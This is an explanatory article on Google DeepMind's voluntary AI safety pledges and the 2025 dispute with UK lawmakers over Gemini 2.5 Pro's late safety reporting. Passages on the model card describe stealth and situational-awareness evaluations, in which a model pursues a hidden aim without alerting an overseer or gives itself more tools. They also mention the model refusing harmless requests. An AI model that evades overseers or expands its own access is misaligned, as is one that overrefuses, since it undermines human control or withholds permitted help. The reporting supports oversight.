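# Google DeepMind's voluntary AI safety commitments and the 2025 accusation by UK lawmakers that it broke them

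## What Google promised in 2023 and 2024

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads it. Between July 2023 and May 2024, Google made several voluntary pledges about testing its most capable models and reporting the results. In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which about 60 UK lawmakers from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking these pledges. They objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) and TIME both covered the letter.

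The accusation is based on a few short documents, none of which is a law. It also depends on some industry terms that newcomers need to know first.

### Models, tests and testers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program, translate and answer questions, whereas older systems did one job each. In July 2023 the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of the most powerful models at the time, and their makers have since replaced all three several times.

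When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model card, a document that describes what the model can do, where it fails and, often briefly, how the company tested it for danger. Some companies call theirs a "system card", and Fortune (2025) treated both terms as names for the same kind of safety research report. The cards vary greatly in length between companies. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, they generally detail test procedures and results, and several published around early 2025 contained worrying evidence of dangerous abilities. In the broad sense, a safety report is any published account of a model's safety tests and their results, whether in a model card or a longer document.

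The tests themselves go by the name of evaluations. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines them as thorough assessments of the properties of a system that bear on safety, and sets out four areas to examine:

- whether a model makes it easier for someone to commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon;
- what it does to society, for instance through bias or manipulation;
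- how well its safeguards hold up against people determined to get around them;
- whether it shows abilities that could let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

Some of these tests are automated. In others, known as red-teaming, people try by hand to make the system misbehave. The same government paper acknowledges that tests may fail to find the limits of what a model can do and may not establish that its safeguards work, so a good result is weaker evidence than it may look.

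The companies that build the models do most of this testing themselves. In 2023 the UK government complained that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results, and that developers had no common standard of quality. These concerns led to interest in outside testers, which are government bodies, companies or researchers, independent of the developer, that examine a model for risks. METR, a research non-profit that specialises in the safety of frontier models, is one. Government testers have an advantage with weapons and other matters of national security, because the relevant knowledge is often secret.

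The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the outside tester that matters most in this dispute. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and described it as the first state-backed organisation to focus on the safety of advanced AI. Ilott and Leung note in *Our First Year* that it took its present name on 14 February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

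The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after their release, researches safeguards, and briefs ministers and allied governments. Before the move, it reported £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, and listed pre-release access to leading models among its resources. It has little formal power. The UK government wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The government also wrote that the institute and private companies would exchange information voluntarily.

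### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce promises that his administration had sought from them. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the chief executives of four AI developers, including Google, in May, and the administration had since consulted 20 other governments about the commitments.

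The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight numbered commitments under three headings. Commitments 1 and 2 come under safety, 3 and 4 under security, and the rest under trust. In brief, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and bias;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum that they would establish or join (Google co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that same month);
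3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from their own insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of showing that AI produced a picture or a recording;
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
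8. build advanced AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. The companies intended all the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

Eight more companies joined the list on 12 September 2023, in what the White House called a second round: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

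Google DeepMind's parent company, Google, made this pledge. The White House listed the signatory as "Google", and the company published its statement, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, on its corporate blog. The news report *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Pledge AI Safety and Security at White House* attributes the post to Kent Walker, Google's President of Global Affairs. The post does not mention Google DeepMind, which was then three months old. Much of it lists things Google was already doing, such as following its 2018 AI Principles and paying bounties to people who find security flaws. It also includes one commitment on reporting in Google's own words, to continue "sharing regular progress reports on our work".

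### The Hiroshima code of conduct

On 30 October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a code of conduct for AI developers (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The code was part of the Hiroshima Process, the group's negotiations on common principles for AI, which Japan led. The G7 leaders formally welcomed the code in a joint statement (G7, 2023).

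The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". Eight of them follow the White House commitments closely, in places almost word for word. Both documents, for example, list models that copy themselves among the dangers to test for. Action 3, on public reporting, corresponds to the White House's commitment 6. The other three actions, which have no direct equivalent among the White House's eight headings, are to adopt and disclose risk management policies, help write international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property in training data.

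The G7 governments described the code as "voluntary guidance" and mostly wrote it as a set of things organisations "should" do. Companies, universities, public bodies and charities could all endorse it, but the text does not list those that did, so Google's tie to it is harder to document than its ties to the American and Korean pledges. Nolan reports that Google signed. Walker wrote in July 2023 that the White House commitments would support the G7's efforts, but that was three months before the code existed.

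### The Seoul commitments

In November 2023, the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies reached an understanding on testing new models. The UK and South Korea jointly hosted the follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the opening day, the two governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In their coverage of the lawmakers' letter, TIME and Nolan both date this pledge to February 2024, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and its press release are both dated 21 May 2024.

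Nine of the 16 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives the countries of the other seven: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). Four more joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

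The agreement groups eight paragraphs, with Roman numerals, under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V concern the management of risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to people outside it. In the text that the UK government first published, the organisations undertake to:

- **I.** assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use, including before deployment, and consider the results of outside tests as appropriate;
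- **II.** set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and check how close their models come to them;
- **III.** explain what measures they will use to keep risks within those thresholds;
- **IV.** lay down what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
- **V.** keep investing in their ability to do all of this;
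- **VI.** assign the roles, responsibilities and resources that the work needs;
- **VII.** be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, subject to exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, and share more detail with trusted bodies;
- **VIII.** explain how, if at all, governments, researchers and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework.

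The thresholds are the main addition to what the companies had promised in Washington. A company that follows paragraphs II to IV has to decide in advance how much danger is too much and publish its decision. The agreement also called for each organisation to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

The introduction to the Seoul text matters to the later dispute. In it the organisations "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", and the eight practices that follow are the eight White House commitments, in the same order and nearly the same words. One of them is public reporting of a model's abilities and limits, so Google made a version of that promise a second time, now before the British and South Korean governments. The introduction also allows an organisation to change its approach to the eight paragraphs as the science develops, provided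 that it gives its reasons publicly.

Two definitions at the end of the document set its scope. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An organisation's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, even though its AI laboratory grew out of a London company.

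Google DeepMind was much more visible in Seoul than it had been in Washington. The text of the Seoul commitments lists "Google", but the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind". Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's General Counsel and Head of Governance, spoke for the company and predicted that the commitments would "help establish important best practices on frontier AI safety". A complaint about the Seoul pledge can therefore reasonably name either the laboratory or its parent. Google as a whole made the White House commitments, which cover Google DeepMind because it is part of the company.

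None of these pledges created a monitor or a penalty, so even a clear breach would bring no fine or order under them. The White House called its commitments a first step towards binding rules, and a lawyers' note on JD Supra described the duties in them as non-binding. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, points out that the White House had set out no way to hold the companies to account. The G7 governments promised to develop monitoring tools later. Under the Seoul text, the companies report on their own progress. PauseAI, the group behind the lawmakers' letter, acknowledges in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that the commitments were voluntary. The only remaining check is public criticism, which depends on someone outside the company noticing a breach.

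### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the document it needed for the Seoul deadline on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. This was the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model nears them. According to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the company studies how a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum ability the model would need to play a part in it, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. It then runs "early warning evaluations", tests meant to raise the alarm before a model reaches that level. If a model sets one off, the company applies a plan that may include tighter security against theft of the model and stricter limits on its use. The plan is meant to take account of the model's benefits as well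 as its risks.

The first version of the framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research, where the concern is that AI could speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that Google DeepMind would repeat the tests each time the computing power behind a model grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In May 2024, Dragan and colleagues wrote that these risks were beyond the capabilities of models at the time. They called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025.

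Google signed the Seoul commitments, but Google DeepMind wrote the framework, so it matters whether the framework covers the whole company. Dragan and colleagues say it complements Google's existing safety practices and helps the company keep to its AI Principles. The commentary *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* goes further and interprets it as applying explicitly to all of Google.

Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reports that Google published a second version on 4 February 2025, a week before the summit in Paris. It added methods for dealing with models that might deceive the people in charge of them. Google had already met the deadline with the first version, almost nine months early. However, the framework is a general plan, and publishing it did not show how any particular model had performed in the tests.

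## The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lawmakers' letter and Google's answer

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying it beat rival systems on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google labelled the release "experimental", its term for a model that the public can use before the company calls it finished. Google published no model card or other account of safety tests. According to Transformer, the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

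PauseAI writes that anyone could use the model for free from the first day. TIME reports that Google gave it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days later, saying on X that it wanted more people to have the model as soon as possible. On either account, the general public had the model before 3 April, when Google first gave a reason for the missing model card.

### Three weeks without a model card

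Within days, Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and argued that it broke the White House commitments, in which Google had promised a report for every significant new model more powerful than the industry frontier. Transformer was more worried that, without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model for danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google was now offering a model that supposedly beat theirs. Transformer asked Google DeepMind for comment but had received no answer by publication.

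Google's first known reply came on 2 April, when a Google DeepMind spokesperson wrote to Fortune that the company had run development tests and "assurance evaluations" before the release, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that built the model, and Google uses the results when deciding whether to release it.

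A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. According to TIME's account of the interview, Doshi said Google had already run the safety tests. She said an experimental release was meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch, and that Google would publish the model card at that launch. Much of the later argument is about whether such a release counts as deployment.

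Google had still not published the model card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn's story appeared in Fortune. They had also asked Google whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to UK AISI or its American equivalent, the US AI Safety Institute. Google did not address the question in its statement, although it had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models to test. The lawmakers later made this silence one of the main charges in their letter.

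### The model card of 16 April

Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then it was calling the model a "preview" instead of an experiment. PauseAI describes the preview as essentially the same model. This is supported by a footnote added in May, in which Google renamed "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The card therefore describes the model people had already been using.

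Press accounts differ on the card's length. Nolan, in Fortune, gives six pages, and TIME gives eight. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, so TIME's figure includes the cover. The seventh page has little more than a six-item list of safeguards, which may explain Nolan's lower count.

Much of the card describes what the model can do, and a full-page table compares its benchmark scores with those of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The part on ethics and safety takes up about two pages. Google lists the kinds of tests it used: automated and human tests during training, red-teaming by people and by software, assurance evaluations, and tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google also says its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the evidence and made the release decisions.

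Google reported few results from the tests it listed. It gave figures only for five automated measures, each as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, including how often the model broke Google's content policies and how well it followed instructions while remaining safe. For the assurance evaluations, Google reported "low violation rates" without a number. It gave no results for human red-teaming or for the Frontier Safety Framework tests, the ones that cover weapons and hacking. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused some harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did so. It did not mention outside testers.

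Google said a report on dangerous abilities was "coming soon" and promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and offered two possible explanations for it (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might have released its most powerful model before finishing the safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all Google users. Bankston also disliked Google's plan to publish a full report "once per model family". Developers often adapt a model for a special purpose such as programming, and the adapted version can behave quite differently from the original,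 so a single report might not cover it.

### The longer card and its results

Google published the results on dangerous capabilities on 28 April, 34 days after the release, when it replaced the first model card with a 17-page version. It revised the card again on 9 May to add a newer version of the model. The figures below come from the May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and concern the March model.

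Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google sets an alert threshold well below each Critical Capability Level as an early warning. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. The method relies on abilities growing fairly steadily from one model to the next, so Google also tests after any exceptional jump.

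Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it crossed one alert threshold, in hacking. Google tested this with two sets of challenges. In the older set, the model had to break into a simulated server and find hidden information. It solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones, where "hard" means the level of an experienced security professional. In the newer, more demanding set, which Google built from patterns in real attacks, it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

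Google concluded that the model still lacked some of the skills needed for real operations, but its results were good enough to trigger an alert for "Cyber Uplift Level 1", the level at which a model would cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought that a revised model might reach that level within months, and it began a response plan with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. An alert is an early warning and does not show that the March model was dangerous. Still, the public had been using the model for more than a month before Google disclosed the alert.

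To test the model on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google asked it multiple-choice questions and had experts judge its answers to open-ended ones. The model scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark, and its open-ended answers were often more detailed and accurate. According to Google, those answers did not consistently get a user through the most difficult stages of making a weapon. Google's internal open-ended questions did not cover chemical weapons, but it wrote in the longer card that "third party external testers" included chemistry in their own assessments. It did not name these testers and said it was reporting only its internal results.

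The results on AI research are harder to interpret. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take a skilled person several hours each, and omitted the two that need internet access. The summary table gives an average score of 0.73, measured against a good human-written solution, but elsewhere in the same document Google puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. Google had recalculated the first figure in May using METR's method but did not list the second among its corrections, so the two are hard to reconcile. Google had no dedicated tests for one of the critical levels, at which a model would greatly speed up AI progress. It answered "likely no" on whether the model had reached that level.

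The last group of tests concerned deception. In the stealth challenges, the model had to pursue a hidden aim without alerting an overseer, for instance by cheating at a customer-service job. Other challenges tested whether it could understand its own situation and change it, for example by giving itself access to more tools. The model solved 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 situational awareness challenges, and Google judged these abilities too weak to threaten human control.

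Google also recalculated the five scores from the first card. A minus sign means fewer violations than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a plus sign means better tone or instruction-following.

| Measure, for the March model | Card of 16 April | Card as revised on 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations in text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Policy violations across languages | −2.1% | −2.1% |
| Policy violations in answers about images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
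| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google explained that it had improved its tests and that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The differences are still large. The improvement on images almost disappeared, the one on instructions shrank by two thirds, and the one on text nearly doubled. Neither card gives the rate of violations, only the improvement over the model's predecessor.

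The longer card also doesn't settle Bankston's question about whether Google had finished testing by 25 March, because Google did not date the tests for dangerous abilities. Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. In the April card, Google wrote that it ran its evaluations "prior to release" and listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among them. The May edition omits "prior to release" from the corresponding sentence. That may be ordinary editing, since the document now covered two versions of the model.

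### The technical report and the protest

The promised technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the experimental release. Google Cloud's developer documentation page, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, gives the same date for the stable version of the model. Nolan places the report in late June, months after the full release, but Google's dates suggest the two came out together. If so, Google did what it said in April it would do.

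The report covers the whole Gemini 2.5 family and some earlier models. Most of it describes how Google built them and how well they perform, and it discusses safety evaluations towards the end. In the introduction, Google claims that the 2.5 models kept "robust" safety scores while becoming much more helpful and less likely to lecture users. According to PauseAI, none of the reports Google published between April and June named the outside testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

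PauseAI took this complaint to Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the event as the group's biggest protest up to that time. The group's registration page of the same name lists 129 people as having gone, though a sign-up page is weak evidence of attendance.

PauseAI wrote that current models could not cause mass destruction, and that the danger lay in the precedent. It argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, nobody would be able to hold them to those promises once the risks and the pressure of competition had grown. PauseAI's ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development, but here it asked only that Google keep its existing promises. Its three demands reappeared word for word in the lawmakers' letter two months later.

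### The letter of 29 August

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) was sent under the campaign group's name and address. The group's volunteers had gathered support by emailing their members of Parliament, and *One Year of PauseAI UK*, a review of its own work, lists writing the letter among its achievements. The lawmakers who signed it joined a campaign in which PauseAI UK had been making the same complaint since at least June.

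Both TIME and Nolan reported 60 signatories. The letter's page lists 63, and a count of the names confirms it:

| Where they sit | Signatories |
|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 |
| House of Lords | 22 (20 peers and 2 bishops) |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 |

TIME saw the letter before publication, so the press may have used an earlier total. The term "UK lawmakers" is broad. Of the 63 signatories in the table, 36 sit in the Parliament at Westminster, only 14 of them elected, and the other 27 belong to the three devolved legislatures. PauseAI UK says that the signatories come from more than ten parties and that four civil society organisations also supported the letter.

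The best-known signatories are members of the House of Lords, including Lord Browne of Ladyton (Des Browne), a former Defence Secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. In a comment published with the letter, Kidron argued that voluntary promises work only if people can find out when a company tested a model and who did the testing.

The letter's central accusation is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the openness about outside testing that paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments requires. The signatories made four specific complaints:

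- Google published no safety report when it released the model on 25 March.
- The model card that appeared "a month later" was minimal and had no substantive detail about outside tests.
- Google refused to confirm to journalists whether government bodies such as UK AISI had taken part.
- Google could not escape its obligations by calling the model experimental, because a model that anyone on the internet can use is already deployed.

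Some of the letter's claims are imprecise. The first model card appeared 22 days after the release, not a month. Fortune had reported that Google's statement did not answer the question about government testers, which is slightly milder than saying Google refused to answer. The letter also does not mention the longer card of 28 April, in which Google published the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. But the letter's complaint about external testing applies to that card too, since it mentions external testers without naming them or giving their findings.

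The letter relies on the Seoul commitments alone. Transformer and Fortune had based much of their criticism on the White House commitments, which more explicitly promise a report for each significant release. British lawmakers had an obvious reason to prefer the Seoul ones, since their government had co-hosted the summit and published the text.

PauseAI UK and the signatories asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

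1. define "deployment" so that it includes any model the public can use;
2. publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
3. state, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers are involved and exactly when they do their testing.

All three concern disclosure. The signatories did not accuse Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro untested or ask it to withdraw the model. They also did not ask for the moratorium that PauseAI ultimately wants, so a lawmaker could sign without supporting one.

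In the rest of the letter, the signatories explained why they thought a late report mattered. They reminded Hassabis that he had said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work, might arrive within five years. They also cited estimates by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers, that advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. They were troubled that Google, which had helped set the safety standards, would be among the first to abandon them.

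Other AI companies were open to similar complaints. TIME noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published no safety report for Grok 4, a model released in July. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a tool for long searches, 22 days after releasing the product in February, the same delay as for Google's first card. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London).

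### Google's answer

Google's spokespeople said in a statement quoted by both TIME and Nolan that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. They said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by UK AISI and other outside testers. Google also told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting processes, which it described as transparent.

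Google also gave TIME information that it had withheld from Fortune in April. It confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, but only after the public release. It also named three of its other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and described them as part of a diverse group of experts. TIME published these details in the article that broke the news of the letter, five months after the model's release. They answered one of the letter's complaints, but Google did not put them in the model card, where someone checking the model's safety would be more likely to look.

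The quoted statements do not take up the letter's demands for a definition of deployment and a timetable for future reports.

### Three views of the dispute

#### Google broke its word

The signatories call Google's conduct a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and a breach of trust with governments and the public, and deny that the argument is about semantics or technicalities. PauseAI's background document is more careful. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I, which covers risk assessment before deployment and the use of outside results "as appropriate", by publishing late and leaving outside testing out of its first model card. It claims that Google explicitly violated paragraph VIII by not disclosing whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked directly.

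Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that the leading laboratories had promised these reports voluntarily, first to the Biden administration and then under the G7 code. If they could not meet even their most basic commitments on safety and transparency, he argued, they were releasing models too quickly. He included other companies in this criticism and called the general pattern a race to the bottom.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a broader criticism in the same article. She argued that responsible innovation requires a company to be open about what its system can do, and that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose makers planned to examine its safety after selling it. Her criticism would apply even if Google had never signed anything, so it supports the lawmakers' concern more than their reading of the Seoul text.

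#### Google kept its word

Google has maintained throughout that it kept its promises. When the first model card appeared in April, a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In statements between April and August, Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, published a model card as the product moved beyond the experimental stage, and published a full technical report when the model family was ready. It also said that outside testers, including a government institute, had examined the model.

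By Google's account, the weeks without a safety report were a normal part of how it releases models. This defence assumes that an experimental release is less than a full launch, and that the pledges are flexible about when reports must appear and how much they must disclose about outsiders' involvement.

#### The pledges are too loose to settle it

It is also possible that the pledges are worded too vaguely for either side to prove that Google kept or broke them.

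The scope of the White House commitments, for example, depends on the version. The July 2023 version, which Google signed, covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the White House changed this in September 2023, when eight more companies joined. The September version instead compares a model with the most advanced one the company itself had produced. The best model yet from a company some way behind its competitors could therefore fall under the September version but not the July one.

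Gemini 2.5 Pro easily fits the September wording, because Google described it in the April card as its most advanced model for complex tasks. Applying the July wording requires more judgement, because the model leads on most but not all tests in the card's benchmark table. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it at repairing real software, by 70.3% to 63.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did so at answering factual questions, by 62.5% to 52.9%. The July wording includes no method for weighing such results when deciding whether a model is "overall" more powerful. Nolan and Kahn thought that the July version "almost certainly" covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not claim otherwise in its quoted replies.

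## Whether a safety report was due on the day of release

Google published its first account of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests 22 days after the release, and its results on dangerous abilities 34 days after. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for such a report. PauseAI UK tacitly accepts this in the lawmakers' letter by demanding a timetable, which would be pointless if Google had already agreed to one. To show that Google was late, its critics have to argue that the wording implies a deadline.

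### What Google owed under White House commitment 6

The companies promised in commitment 6 to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations a company has run, any serious limitations of the model, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial tests used to judge its "fitness for deployment". A company may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

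Nothing in the commitment concerns timing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* splits the commitment into seven yes-or-no tests based on its wording, none of which concerns when a report appears. Google devoted its launch post on 25 March to benchmark scores and coding examples. On that day it would have passed only the test on capabilities and perhaps the one on appropriate uses.

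The best textual support for a same-day report is in the introduction to the July 2023 document. The White House wrote there that companies must make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this means testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". If making a product safe includes publishing the results, companies have to publish them before release. But the introduction is the White House's summary of its principles. The companies' promises are in the numbered list below it, and commitment 6 does not say that reports must come before release.

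The stated purpose of commitment 6 also favours the critics. In the White House text, the companies accepted that users should know what an AI system can do and where it falls short. Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had no official account of its limitations for the first three weeks. The version names in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* date the next version to 6 May, only eight days after the results on the earlier version's dangerous abilities became public.

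The duty applies to "public releases", which on an ordinary reading means any version the public can use, finished or not, so Google's explanation that the release was experimental does not help it much. Google could still argue that a particular release was not "significant", but that would be hard for a model it introduced as "our most intelligent AI model".

Google's reporting schedule also does not fit the commitment well. In the first model card, Google wrote that it would publish a technical report once per model family and reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences". Commitment 6 calls for a report on every significant release. Under Google's schedule, a strong new model released between fuller reports could have only a short model card.

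### Which models commitment 6 covers

The commitments required a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro only if the model was within their scope. The July 2023 version, which Google signed, requires a model to be ahead of the "current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of models it must surpass. "Current" could mean as of July 2023, which would fix the threshold at GPT-4's level, or as of each model's release, which would raise the threshold whenever a better model came out.

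In July 2023 both readings led to the same conclusion, so early commentators did not have to choose between them. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, used GPT-4 as the threshold and warned that the commitments would not apply to models no more capable than it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) described them as applying only to the next generation of models.

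With a fixed bar, Gemini 2.5 Pro is plainly covered, since it came out two years and several generations after GPT-4. With a moving bar, Google's own advertising is the main evidence. In the launch post Google claimed:

- first place on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, "by a significant margin";
- the lead in mathematics and science on the GPQA and AIME 2025 tests;
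- 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by subject experts, which was the best score for a model working without tools.

Of these, LMArena comes closest to an "overall" measure, because its users can ask about anything. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, put the lead at 40 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. By the standard formula, people would prefer Gemini's answer to the runner-up's about 56% of the time, which is a clear lead but not a huge one. Besides the exceptions in Google's own table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led LMArena's separate ranking for web development, and OpenAI's o1-pro scored 82.3 to Gemini's 54.1 on a word puzzle benchmark. Even so, thezvi called the model "very, very clearly state of the art across the board".

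In its later technical report, Google claimed that the Gemini 2 models together advanced the "Pareto frontier" of capability and cost, meaning the best performance available at each price. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the scope clause applied, because the clause does not depend on price and a cheap model can advance that frontier without being more powerful than its rivals.

The pledge covers only models that surpass the best existing model, not those that match it, so a company could avoid reporting by claiming less for its product. Google made strong claims for its model and would now struggle to argue that it was not ahead overall.

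The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, covers models based on how they compare with the company's own best model. Its commitment 6 is identical to the July version's. It is unclear whether the September scope also replaced the July scope for the first seven companies, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July wording. This doesn't matter for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which easily fits the September scope.

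Google's promise also still applied after the change of US government. The Trump administration withdrew Biden's executive order on AI, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that the voluntary commitments remained in place.

### What the Seoul text adds

It is simpler to tell which models the Seoul commitments cover. Under them, a frontier model only has to "match or exceed" the most advanced models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would be covered even if it only equalled them.

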